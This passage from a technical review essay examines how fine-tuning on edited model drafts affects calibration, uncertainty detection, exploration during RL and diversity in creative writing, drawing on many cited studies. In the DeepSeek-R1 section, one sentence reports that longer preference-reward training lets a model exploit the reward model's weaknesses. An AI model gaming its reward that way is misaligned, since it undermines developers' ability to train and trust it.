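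A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. But that confidence doesn't help anyone tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every wrong answer above every right one give 1.

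Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures disagreement among sampled answers. One samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. In the original method, two answers go in the same group if a separate model judges that each implies the other, so "It opened in 1931" and "The opening was in 1931" count as one answer. Seven answers for 1931 and three for 1932 give a semantic entropy of 0.61, while ten answers for 1931 give zero.

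### When disagreement is worth keeping

Suppose 70% of independent writers answer A to a certain kind of question and 30% answer B. The drafting model usually answers A and editors rarely change it, so 90% of the edited demonstrations give A. SFT should in principle reproduce these proportions, so a model trained on the independent answers learns 70/30 and a model trained on the edited drafts learns 90/10. Which model has the better probabilities depends on how often A is right.

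Log loss charges a model −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. If A is right a fraction r of the time and the model gives A probability p, the expected loss is

−r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

| How often A is right | Expected loss at 70/30 | Expected loss at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Editing makes the probabilities worse in the first case and better in the second, and the two models' probabilities are equally good when A is right about 81% of the time. Accuracy is the same for both models, since A is the most likely answer for each. The writers' disagreement is therefore useful only when it reflects real uncertainty. If 30% of them chose B because they didn't look the answer up, their demonstrations train the model to give B too much probability.

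Narrowing also makes real doubt harder to detect from samples. Suppose a model gives answer A to a doubtful question 70% of the time before editing and 90% of the time after it. The chance that ten samples all give A rises from 3% to 35%. If the model gives its usual answer 99% of the time on questions it knows well, ten samples will all agree on about 90% of those questions. Checking for unanimous answers would therefore separate the easy questions from the doubtful ones quite well before editing, but much less well after it.

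If training has made a model overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, a developer can partly undo the damage by raising the temperature. A temperature of about 2.6 turns a 90/10 split back into 70/30. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, on several tests. But a temperature applies to every question, so it would lower a correct 90% as well as one that came from the drafting model's habits.

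There is some evidence that the uncertainty a model acquires in pretraining is informative about whether its answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that when base models answered directly, the share of sampled answers with a given meaning was usually close to the probability that the answer was right. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. Later training or reasoning before answering could break the match.

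Even if a company collected a 70/30 split, the finished model might not reproduce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to draw answers at random in given proportions. It measured the error as total variation distance, on which a shift from 70/30 to 90/10 counts as 0.2. The instruction-tuned models had larger errors than their base models, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developers describe only SFT for that model, so preference training isn't needed to produce an error of this size. But the base models weren't reliable at this task either, and following an instruction to be random is different from reproducing proportions learned from demonstrations.

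### When ten samples agree

Liu has the most direct evidence on how narrow answers affect error detection, though Liu's claim that preference training causes most of the narrowing is disputed. The main test sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, and for 40% of the questions all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, whether the repeated answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on them is 0.5 by definition. Token entropy, which needs only one answer, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions, which is slightly better than guessing.

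The 40% depends heavily on how one groups the answers and on which model one tests:

| Model and questions | Grouping method | Questions with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 790 questions | Shared pairs of characters | 40% |
| Main test, 790 questions | Embeddings | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B, 200 questions | Shared pairs of characters | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, 200 questions | Mutual implication, three judging models | 6% to 9% |
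| Llama 3.2 3B, 200 questions | Shared pairs of characters | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 200 questions | Shared pairs of characters | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, 50 questions | Embeddings, two embedding models | 78% and 92% |

Mistral's answers look almost completely varied under the implication test and almost completely uniform under embeddings. This is partly because a model can word one answer in many ways. If ten people said in different words that watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, embeddings would correctly group their answers together. The implication test is much stricter and separates two answers if one adds a detail. But the two embedding models barely agreed on how many groups each question's answers formed (a correlation of 0.03). Liu takes their similar overall rates as a sign that the result is robust, but it seems more natural to conclude that at least one of them is a poor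 guide to which questions have uniform answers.

Uniform answers may also explain less of the detection failure than the argument requires. On the 60% of questions where the answers formed several groups, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.572, compared with 0.587 for token entropy. So even when the samples disagreed, this revealed little about which answers were wrong. A model may consistently repeat the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests because they are common on the web. Liu compares how varied the base and finished models' answers are, but not how well disagreement among each model's answers predicts its errors, so we can't tell whether the base model's extra variety would have helped.

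One result is weak evidence that variety helps. On 200 of the questions, with longer answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.625 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.548 in the main test. But the main test used a different model, shorter answers and more questions.

Asking the model directly whether its answers were true worked no better. It judged about 90% of its TruthfulQA answers to be true when only 42% were correct, and its judgments had an AUROC of 0.427, which is worse than guessing. Raising the temperature didn't restore the lost disagreement. In a smaller test with five samples per question, all five answers fell into a single group for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and for 38% at 1.5.

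The results were more encouraging on math, where token entropy had an AUROC of 0.724 on GSM8K. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But keeping the shortest half raised it to 96.0%, so a word count would have worked better on this task.

Two proposals try to make disagreement between samples a better sign of a wrong answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses RL to reward samples for agreeing when they are right and disagreeing when they are wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) changes the demonstrations, so it is the closest of these studies to the question of edited drafts. It uses SFT to train the model on several reference answers to each prompt, all with the same meaning but different wording. This is almost the reverse of the 70/30 example, where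 the answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy would put all the reference answers in one group, so the method can improve that measure only if training on varied wording also makes the model's answers vary more in meaning on questions it can't answer reliably.

### What SFT does to calibration

Most other studies compare a model before and after training, or change the loss function. They don't vary how alike the demonstrations are, so they show what SFT does in general, and we can only infer what further effect edited drafts might have.

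*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Based on the probabilities of the four options, average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. The tuned models' ECE rose to 0.22 when the question was in the chat format that assistants normally use. Accuracy rose by about 5 points in all. Confidence stated as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat high" was also worse calibrated after tuning. These models had gone through preference training as well as SFT, so the comparison can't show which caused the worse calibration.

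Part of the problem is unrelated to demonstrations. Depending on how the researchers asked, the models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it.

An older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), is more relevant to model-written data. It fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on equal-sized samples of GPT-written answers and human-labeled data. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it identified synthetic data as one of the main causes of poor calibration. This fits the worry about edited drafts, but model-written answers differ from human ones in many ways besides variety, and nobody had edited the answers in this study.

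Developers can reduce the harm with label smoothing. With rate β and a vocabulary of K tokens, it lowers the target for the demonstrator's token from 1 to 1 − β + β/K and raises the target for every other token from 0 to β/K, so the model no longer gains by becoming completely certain. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, with a rate of 0.1 and two multiple-choice tests in 42 and 29 languages. These are the ECE figures for models they trained on Tülu 3's SFT data:

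| Model | Test | Base model | After SFT | After SFT with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.148 |

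SFT made calibration worse in five of the six cases, and smoothing improved on ordinary SFT in all six, with almost no loss of accuracy. But an earlier study, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025), found much smaller benefits for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion. It attributes this to the combination of a small model and a large vocabulary, which limits how confident the model can become.

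That study also links poor calibration to a loss of diversity among the features the model computes internally. Readers interested in edited drafts could easily mistake this for a loss of diversity among demonstrations or answers.

Label smoothing can't replace the writers' disagreement, because it makes the model less sure of answer A without teaching it anything about answer B. With a rate of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each alternative token gets a target probability of one in a million, whether it begins answer B or is nonsense.

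SFT can also improve calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), SFT reduced ECE to around 7% on common-sense questions and about 4% on a content moderation task. RL made the models about 3% more accurate than SFT did, but most of their predictions still had a confidence near 1. These tasks have short, fixed answers, so the model can learn how often each one is right, much as in the 70/30 example.

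*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) seems to show that supervised fine-tuning is about as likely to worsen as to improve a confidence score's ranking of outputs by quality. The study tested 12 scores on six models and three tasks. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 cases and better in 104. Scores based on probability tended to become overconfident, while those based on consistency tended to become underconfident.

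However, the near-even count may be a poor measure of SFT's effect. The changes for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal and opposite, such as +0.209 and −0.208 for one model on translation. We would expect this if the researchers had treated high entropy as a sign of confidence, when it is a sign of doubt. Average token probability has no such ambiguity, and by that score the ranking improved in 13 of 18 cases, including all six on reading comprehension, but got worse for four of the six models on math. The effect of SFT therefore seems to depend on the task, but it may be better overall than the near-even count suggests.

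### Teaching a model to state its doubt

SFT can teach stated confidence directly if the demonstrations include it. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three recent models stated confidence below 50% less than 5% of the time, and that the values clustered near the top of the scale even for wrong answers. Drafts from such models would presumably sound confident too, and an editor who finds no error has little reason to add hedges such as "probably".

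To fix this, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 70% of the time, its right answers get a target of 85% and its wrong ones 35%, so the average target across all its answers is still 70%. During SFT, the model learns the confidence targets from all the answers but the reasoning only from the correct ones. With each of five RL methods, models trained this way before RL had lower calibration error than models that went straight to RL.

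*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also used SFT to teach stated confidence, and reached an ECE of 0.031 on questions like those in training. In its longest attempt with RL alone, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers tuned these RL runs only lightly, so the results don't show that RL can't work.

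In both cases, the demonstrations could teach useful doubt even if they were quite uniform in style, because each included a number that matched the difficulty of the question.

### Learning from annotators who disagree

The best evidence that training on human disagreement improves calibration comes from classification. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. They used either the most popular label for each photograph or the full distribution of labels. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.070 with the popular label, 0.060 with label smoothing and 0.019 with the full distribution. Accuracy was also about one point higher with the full distribution than with the popular label.

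The researchers got the same result when they drew one person's label at random for each photograph on every pass through the data. The expected loss is the same, because averaging the loss over randomly drawn labels gives the loss on the full distribution. But when they kept the same drawn label for 50 passes at a time, the log loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67. Demonstrations resemble these fixed labels, since most prompts have only one demonstration. Even if people write every answer from scratch, the model has to learn how much they disagree from their answers to similar questions.

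When they shuffled the label distributions among the photographs, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance. The amount of disagreement was the same, but it no longer matched the right images. Variety in demonstrations presumably improves calibration only if it matches the question in the same way.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found similar benefits for text. On three datasets, including one about politeness and one about whether one sentence follows from another, training on the full distribution of annotators' labels brought the model's predictions closer to theirs by 32% on average and didn't significantly reduce accuracy. The models were also more uncertain on the examples where people disagreed, though the match was still loose. On the sentence task, the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

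Most of this benefit may not require retraining a model. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied how severe people judged cyberbullying comments to be. All five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. Adjusting the output probabilities of a model trained on majority labels brought it most of the way to matching the annotators, and training on the full distributions of their labels added only a little.

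They also report an argument that ECE is the wrong measure for such questions. If 60% of people call a comment moderate and 40% call it severe, a model that gives those probabilities matches people's judgments exactly. But ECE counts "moderate" as the correct answer, so the model appears 40 points underconfident.

A company that has a model generate the disagreement, instead of collecting it from annotators, may not capture people's uncertainty. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked people to label ambiguous handwritten digits that one model had generated and another had labeled. For about a third of the images, the people's most common label differed from the model's. Classifiers trained on the human labels were uncertain about the same images as people were, while those trained on the model's labels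 were not.

None of these experiments involved long answers. Singh and colleagues say the idea could extend to language models but leave it for others to test. Writing a 300-word answer involves dozens of choices, and two writers who agree about the facts will produce different text, so there is no simple distribution to copy.

But a long answer, unlike a label, can describe the disagreement. An editor can write in a single demonstration that the bridge probably opened in 1931, though some records give 1932, but only if somebody has noticed that the question is doubtful. To find doubtful questions, a company could have a few people answer a sample of its questions before they see any draft. If they see a draft first, they may agree only because they read the same draft, as probably happened with the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

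## Exploration in later reinforcement learning

RL can only reward answers that the model produces. If edited drafts teach a model to use the same method on every problem of a certain kind, and that method fails, RL has nothing to reinforce. A set of demonstrations could therefore give a model high scores right after SFT and still prepare it badly for RL. Researchers call trying different answers exploration, and several have tested how SFT affects it.

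### How a model learns from a group of answers

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes the method. For each question, the model samples a group of g answers, and a program scores them, for example 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Training then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

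If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. DeepSeek samples 16 answers per question and also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. But if all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how often this happens. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, each attempt is independent, and r is the share of correct answers in the group. The variance of the scores within the group is r(1 − r). On average, r equals p and r² equals p² + p(1 − p)/g, so the expected variance is

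E[r(1 − r)] = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

This is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. The chance that all g answers get the same score is (1 − p)^g + p^g. For a hard problem the second term is negligible, so with eight answers, half the groups have identical scores when (1 − p)⁸ = ½, which gives p = 0.083. If the model solves a problem less than 8.3% of the time, most of its groups provide no training signal. The same is true above 91.7%, where most groups are entirely correct. Doubling the group to 16 answers roughly halves the lower threshold, to 4.2%.

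The formula applies to one problem at a time, so a model's average accuracy can be misleading. For example, two models could both average 50%. The first has a 50% chance on every problem, and over 99% of its groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. The second has a 99% chance on half the problems and a 1% chance on the other half, and only about 8% of its groups are mixed. The second model gives nearly the same answer each time it tries a problem, so RL has little to compare.

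Researchers measure this difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt is correct. In the example, pass@10 is 99.9% for the first model and 55% for the second. A high pass@k means the model can find correct answers by trial and error on many problems, so researchers often treat it as a sign of exploration. It can overstate this ability, because a model sometimes reaches the right result by faulty reasoning.

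Suppose only one unusual method solves a problem, and it always works. A model that uses this method in 30% of attempts will solve the problem at least once in 94% of groups of eight attempts. If training on narrower demonstrations has reduced the 30% to 5%, the model will still succeed in 34% of groups, and each success makes it more likely to use the method again. At 0.1%, it will succeed in fewer than 1% of groups. So where answers can be checked automatically, RL can probably repair a moderate narrowing, but it is unlikely to restore a method that the model has almost stopped using.

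RL also narrows models by itself. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a "squeezing effect" in *SPS*. Suppose a model uses one method 85% of the time and three others 5% each. If training lowers one rare method's score until the model stops using it, and the other scores don't change, about nine tenths of the freed probability goes to the dominant method. A model that strongly favors one method before RL could therefore favor it even more afterward, although RL restored a little diversity in Olmo 3's Think lineage. When Huo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, its pass@128 on competition problems did not rise steadily. They then alternated RL with a stage in which the model imitates a sample of its own answers, with extra weight on improbable ones. On one competition set, this raised a smaller model's pass@128 to 63%, 10 points higher than with GRPO alone.

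### Longer SFT, weaker RL

Aphale and Liu also ran an experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming, on 5,000 problems with solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saved it at five points between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each saved version with the same 400 steps of GRPO, using eight answers per problem. They repeated this with three random seeds, and did the same with four versions of the larger DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They tested the models on 40 programming problems.

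| Model and passes through the SFT data | Accuracy before RL | Pass@10 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, 1.0 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 3B, 1.9 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen 3B, 5.8 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, 1.0 | 35.1% | 83.8% | 86.1% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, 1.9 | 38.3% | 86.0% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
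| DeepSeek 6.7B, 5.8 | 41.3% | 85.4% | 88.8% | 87.5% |

Longer SFT raised the Qwen model's accuracy before RL but cut its highest pass@10 during RL from 80.6% to 48.1%. Developers usually choose the most accurate version for RL, but here that version did worst. The DeepSeek model showed no such harm.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the separate test after RL, which used 128 samples per problem instead of 20, the longest-trained Qwen version scored only 4 points below the shortest-trained one and 9 below the best. The longest-trained version also scored higher in that test than at its supposed peak during training, so the two tests evidently differ in more than the number of samples.

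According to Aphale and Liu, long SFT makes the model's answers so similar that most groups get uniform scores, and learning stops. This fits the later part of one run of the longest-trained Qwen version, whose accuracy was 2% at step 200, where the formula implies that 85% of groups are uniform. But that version began RL at 18.7%, well above the threshold. A lack of signal does not easily explain why a model loses most of its accuracy, though it can explain why the model fails to improve or recover.

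An attempt to repair the model casts more doubt on this explanation. Label smoothing during SFT raised accuracy before RL to 60%, where mixed groups should be common, yet pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% during RL. Pass@10 can't be lower than accuracy on one attempt, so the model must have lost most of its ability by the first test, at step 50, for some reason other than uniform groups.

It is also unclear how far the formula explains the DeepSeek model's better results. Aphale and Liu apply it to the model's average accuracy and estimate that at most 3% of its groups would be uniform. But the model failed all ten attempts at about 15% of the test problems, so at least that share of groups of eight on the test set would be entirely wrong. The training problems may have produced fewer uniform groups, because the researchers had removed those that a version of the model always failed or almost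 always solved.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found a similar pattern in math. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for either 2 or 32 passes through the same data. The longer training reduced the average entropy of the next token from 0.184 to 0.024. On five math tests, the model with 32 passes averaged slightly higher before RL (11.8% against 10.8%) but lower after it (17.5% against 20.0%). On customer-service tasks with Qwen3-8B, longer SFT led to a lower score after RL for retail (70.3% against 78.3%) but a higher one for airlines (19.9% against 16.1%).

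The overtrained math model had larger gradients during RL than the other model, but its parameters moved less and its reward rose less, so a simple lack of signal doesn't explain this result either. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that the model has become hard to reshape. They largely reversed it by averaging the overtrained model's parameters with the base model's, then resetting the few neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. The repaired model scored 8.1% before RL and 19.7% afterward. So a low score after SFT doesn't rule out a good result after RL, and damage from too much SFT need not be permanent.

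These experiments vary how long a model trains on its demonstrations, while editing drafts changes the demonstrations themselves. A model can memorize very different answers if it sees each one 32 times, and one pass over uniform answers may leave much of the base model's range of outputs intact. At most, the results suggest that a company with narrow data should avoid training on it for long.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) comes a little closer to testing variety. It compares SFT on repeated examples with SFT on more diverse examples that the model sees only once. The diverse examples gave a score about 5% lower before RL and about 6% higher after it. Here too, repetition and variety change together, so the result can't be attributed to variety alone. Even so, a company that compares edited drafts with answers written from scratch should run the comparison through to the end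 of RL.

### Human solutions to hard problems

If RL depends on exploration, varied human solutions might be good preparation for it. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human solutions to math problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. On problems this hard, every attempt in nearly every sampled group is wrong.

One way to use the human solutions was to fine-tune the model on them in full. Another was to have the model complete a solution from its human-written opening, then fine-tune on the result if it was correct. The researchers' own method, POPE, puts the opening in the prompt and uses RL to reward correct continuations, without training the model to imitate the human text. For each problem, the researchers chose the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once, or a random short one if none worked. Half the training prompts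 had no opening, so that the model also practiced solving the problems alone.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| RL alone | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| RL with human openings in half the prompts (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| SFT on complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT on human openings that the model completed | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |

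Fine-tuning on complete human solutions did much worse than RL alone on the hard problems, and on AIME, an American competition for high-school students, it left the model worse than it had been at the start. In a further test, RL that began from a fine-tuned model solved hardly any more hard problems than RL alone, so the absence of RL does not fully explain the results in the last two rows.

Qu and colleagues explain this as a dilemma. If SFT continues until the model closely fits the human solutions, the model memorizes them and explores very little. If SFT stops early, the model is uncertain but can't write reliably in either its own style or the human one. This agrees with the evidence that unfamiliar answers are harder to learn from. The human solutions were presumably more varied than corrected model drafts would have been, but their variety didn't prevent the problem.

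The openings worked because they helped the model reach points from which it could solve the rest of the problem itself. When the researchers told the model not to restate or revisit the human steps, it solved more problems with the opening but fewer without it. In a sense, this method reverses model-seeded editing, since a person writes the beginning and the model does the rest. A company that pays expert mathematicians might get more from their work by using it as openings than as demonstrations.

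Rewarding entropy made the model's predictions increasingly random without making more of these problems solvable. Training directly for a higher pass@k did worse than the ordinary reward, because spreading probability over more wrong answers does not help a model that almost never finds a right one.

### When SFT helps exploration

SFT can also widen the range of problems a model solves. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared three 7-billion-parameter models: a base model, a version fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and the fine-tuned version after further RL. Each made 640 attempts at 60 AIME problems. SFT raised pass@k well above the base model's, but RL didn't raise it further. Both stages made the final answers less diverse, and RL had the larger effect.

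The fine-tuned model gave a smaller range of answers than the base model but solved more problems. It had learned better reasoning from a much stronger teacher, and many of the lost answers were presumably wrong. Deng and colleagues also measured how many plausible next tokens the model had at each step by counting the fewest tokens that together held 95% of the probability. SFT increased this number, even when all the demonstrations were about math. However, the fine-tuned model could no longer solve some problems that the base model could.

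Starting with SFT can be worthwhile even if it reduces entropy. In *E3-TIR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three models to use tools such as search engines. They report that after SFT, entropy collapsed late in RL and limited further progress. But the models given SFT first averaged slightly higher across ten tests than those trained with RL alone: 44.2% against 43.2%, 49.9% against 49.0%, and 45.7% against 44.9%. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that the collapse made SFT a net loss.

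Exploration can also change when the demonstrations stay the same. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned models on 50,000 records of an AI agent typing commands at a computer terminal. One version learned to predict only the agent's commands, and the other also learned to predict what the terminal displayed in response. With Qwen3-8B, the commands-only version had a slightly higher pass@16 after SFT (24.7% against 22.5%). After identical RL, its pass@16 was lower (23.6% against 27.0%), although it remained better on a single attempt.

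The version that had learned to predict the terminal's output also kept more entropy through RL. Zhang and colleagues tested whether entropy alone explained its advantage by raising the other model's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.64, which made the two models' entropies equal. This changed pass@k by at most 0.7 points, and the model solved no additional tasks. Uncertainty seems to be useful for particular choices, such as which file path or option to put in a command, while a higher temperature adds uncertainty everywhere. But they changed the temperature only after RL, so the test doesn't show whether more entropy during RL would have helped.

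### More solutions per problem

The most relevant experiments change the variety of the demonstrations themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, had strong models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write at least ten different correct solutions to each training question. From these they built two datasets with the same questions. One contained the solutions that differed most from one another and the other those that differed least. They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and then continued with RL on new questions. The tasks were math, programming and finding a path through a maze. These are the averages of their results across all models and tasks:

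| Stage | One attempt, similar solutions | One attempt, varied solutions | Pass@10, similar solutions | Pass@10, varied solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 34.0% | 34.7% | 50.1% | 56.3% |
| After RL with the ordinary reward | 37.7% | 38.8% | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| After RL with a reward for unusual correct answers | 38.1% | 39.3% | 54.2% | 59.0% |

Varied solutions barely changed accuracy on a single attempt, but they raised pass@10 by about 6 points. About two thirds of that advantage remained after ordinary RL, with the varied start having the higher pass@10 in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B on mazes and on programming.

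In the last row, the researchers changed the reward so that a correct answer earned more if it differed from the other correct answers in its group. With this reward, the models that had learned from similar solutions reached a pass@10 of 54.2%, almost matching the models that had learned from varied solutions and then received the ordinary reward. A company that can't afford varied demonstrations may therefore be able to recover much of the benefit later. Raising the sampling temperature was less effective. It often improved pass@10 in the models trained on similar solutions, but usually lowered their accuracy on a single attempt.

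This is good evidence that variety can matter for later RL, but the comparison is more extreme than the choice between edited and human-written answers. Li, Yang and colleagues picked the most and least similar solutions, and the varied set may also have drawn on more teachers. Their datasets have several solutions per question, while most sets of demonstrations have one. A company could come closer to their varied set by having people edit several drafts for each question, from different models and using different methods.

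*CoScale-RL* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the number of solutions per problem but used only one teacher. QwQ-32B wrote ten correct solutions to each of 90 problems in combinatorics and probability. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 or 10 of them per problem and counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 16 attempts was right. Some problems became solvable only when the model trained on more solutions. So several solutions from the same teacher can be useful, even if they share a style. But training on ten solutions per problem also meant training on ten times as much text as training on one, and the test used the training problems, so the gain may not come from variety.

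Adding solutions can also fail to help. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model to write mathematical proofs. SFT on 4,300 correct solutions, each to a different problem, gave better final results than SFT on the full set of 7,500. The smaller set was also more strictly filtered, so the extra solutions may have been lower in quality as well as redundant.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) may help reconcile these findings. It proves, for a simplified model, that SFT generalizes to new kinds of problems if the methods they require appear often enough in the demonstrations. More data helps because it covers more methods and includes more examples of the rare ones. On this view, a second solution is valuable if it adds a method the dataset lacks, but much less so if it only rewords one already there. An edited dataset could therefore keep its uniform style and still prepare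 a model well for RL, if the drafts cover enough methods.

### Edited drafts in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 learned partly from edited drafts and then improved through RL. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the company went back to the base model and began with SFT on thousands of "cold-start" demonstrations, including model outputs that people had refined. It then applied RL, another round of SFT and more RL.

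| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | R1 after cold-start SFT | R1 after its first RL stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese math competition | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

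The edited demonstrations did not prevent later learning. The first RL stage added 15 points on AIME and 16 on CNMO. The finished model was also much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions.

However, R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on CNMO or GPQA. The cold-start data may have limited its exploration, but there are other possible reasons. For example, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, and found that this slightly lowered performance. The company blames the small size of the cold-start dataset for the weaker reasoning right after SFT. It did not train a version of R1 on demonstrations written from scratch, so we can't tell whether those would have allowed more exploration during RL or less.

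For reasoning tasks, edited model drafts might support exploration in later RL better than polished human answers, even if the drafts are less varied. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written solutions can hold back exploration because they often leave out the steps in which a solver reflects on an approach and checks it. People who write up a proof, for example, seldom include their failed attempts. A reasoning model's draft usually includes such attempts, and an editor who only makes it more readable can leave them in.

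This advantage depends on having a reliable way to check answers. For tasks such as writing, where no program can identify a good answer, DeepSeek used human annotation to create demonstrations and kept RL short. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. RL therefore has less opportunity on these tasks to correct what the model learned from the demonstrations.

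## Creative writing

A parent who asks an assistant for a bedtime story may be delighted with one about Elias, a lighthouse keeper, and loses nothing if ten thousand other families hear nearly the same story that evening. The repetition harms people who see many of the stories together, such as a teacher marking thirty of them or an editor with a pile of submissions. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, call this a social dilemma, because each user benefits while the range of writing shrinks.

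A novelist who asks the same assistant for ten opening scenes and gets the same scene seven times is harmed more directly, but the novelist notices and can ask for something else. The parent sees only one story and has no reason to ask for another. A remedy that relies on users to ask for something different may therefore help the novelist but not the teacher or the editor.

### How much assistants repeat themselves

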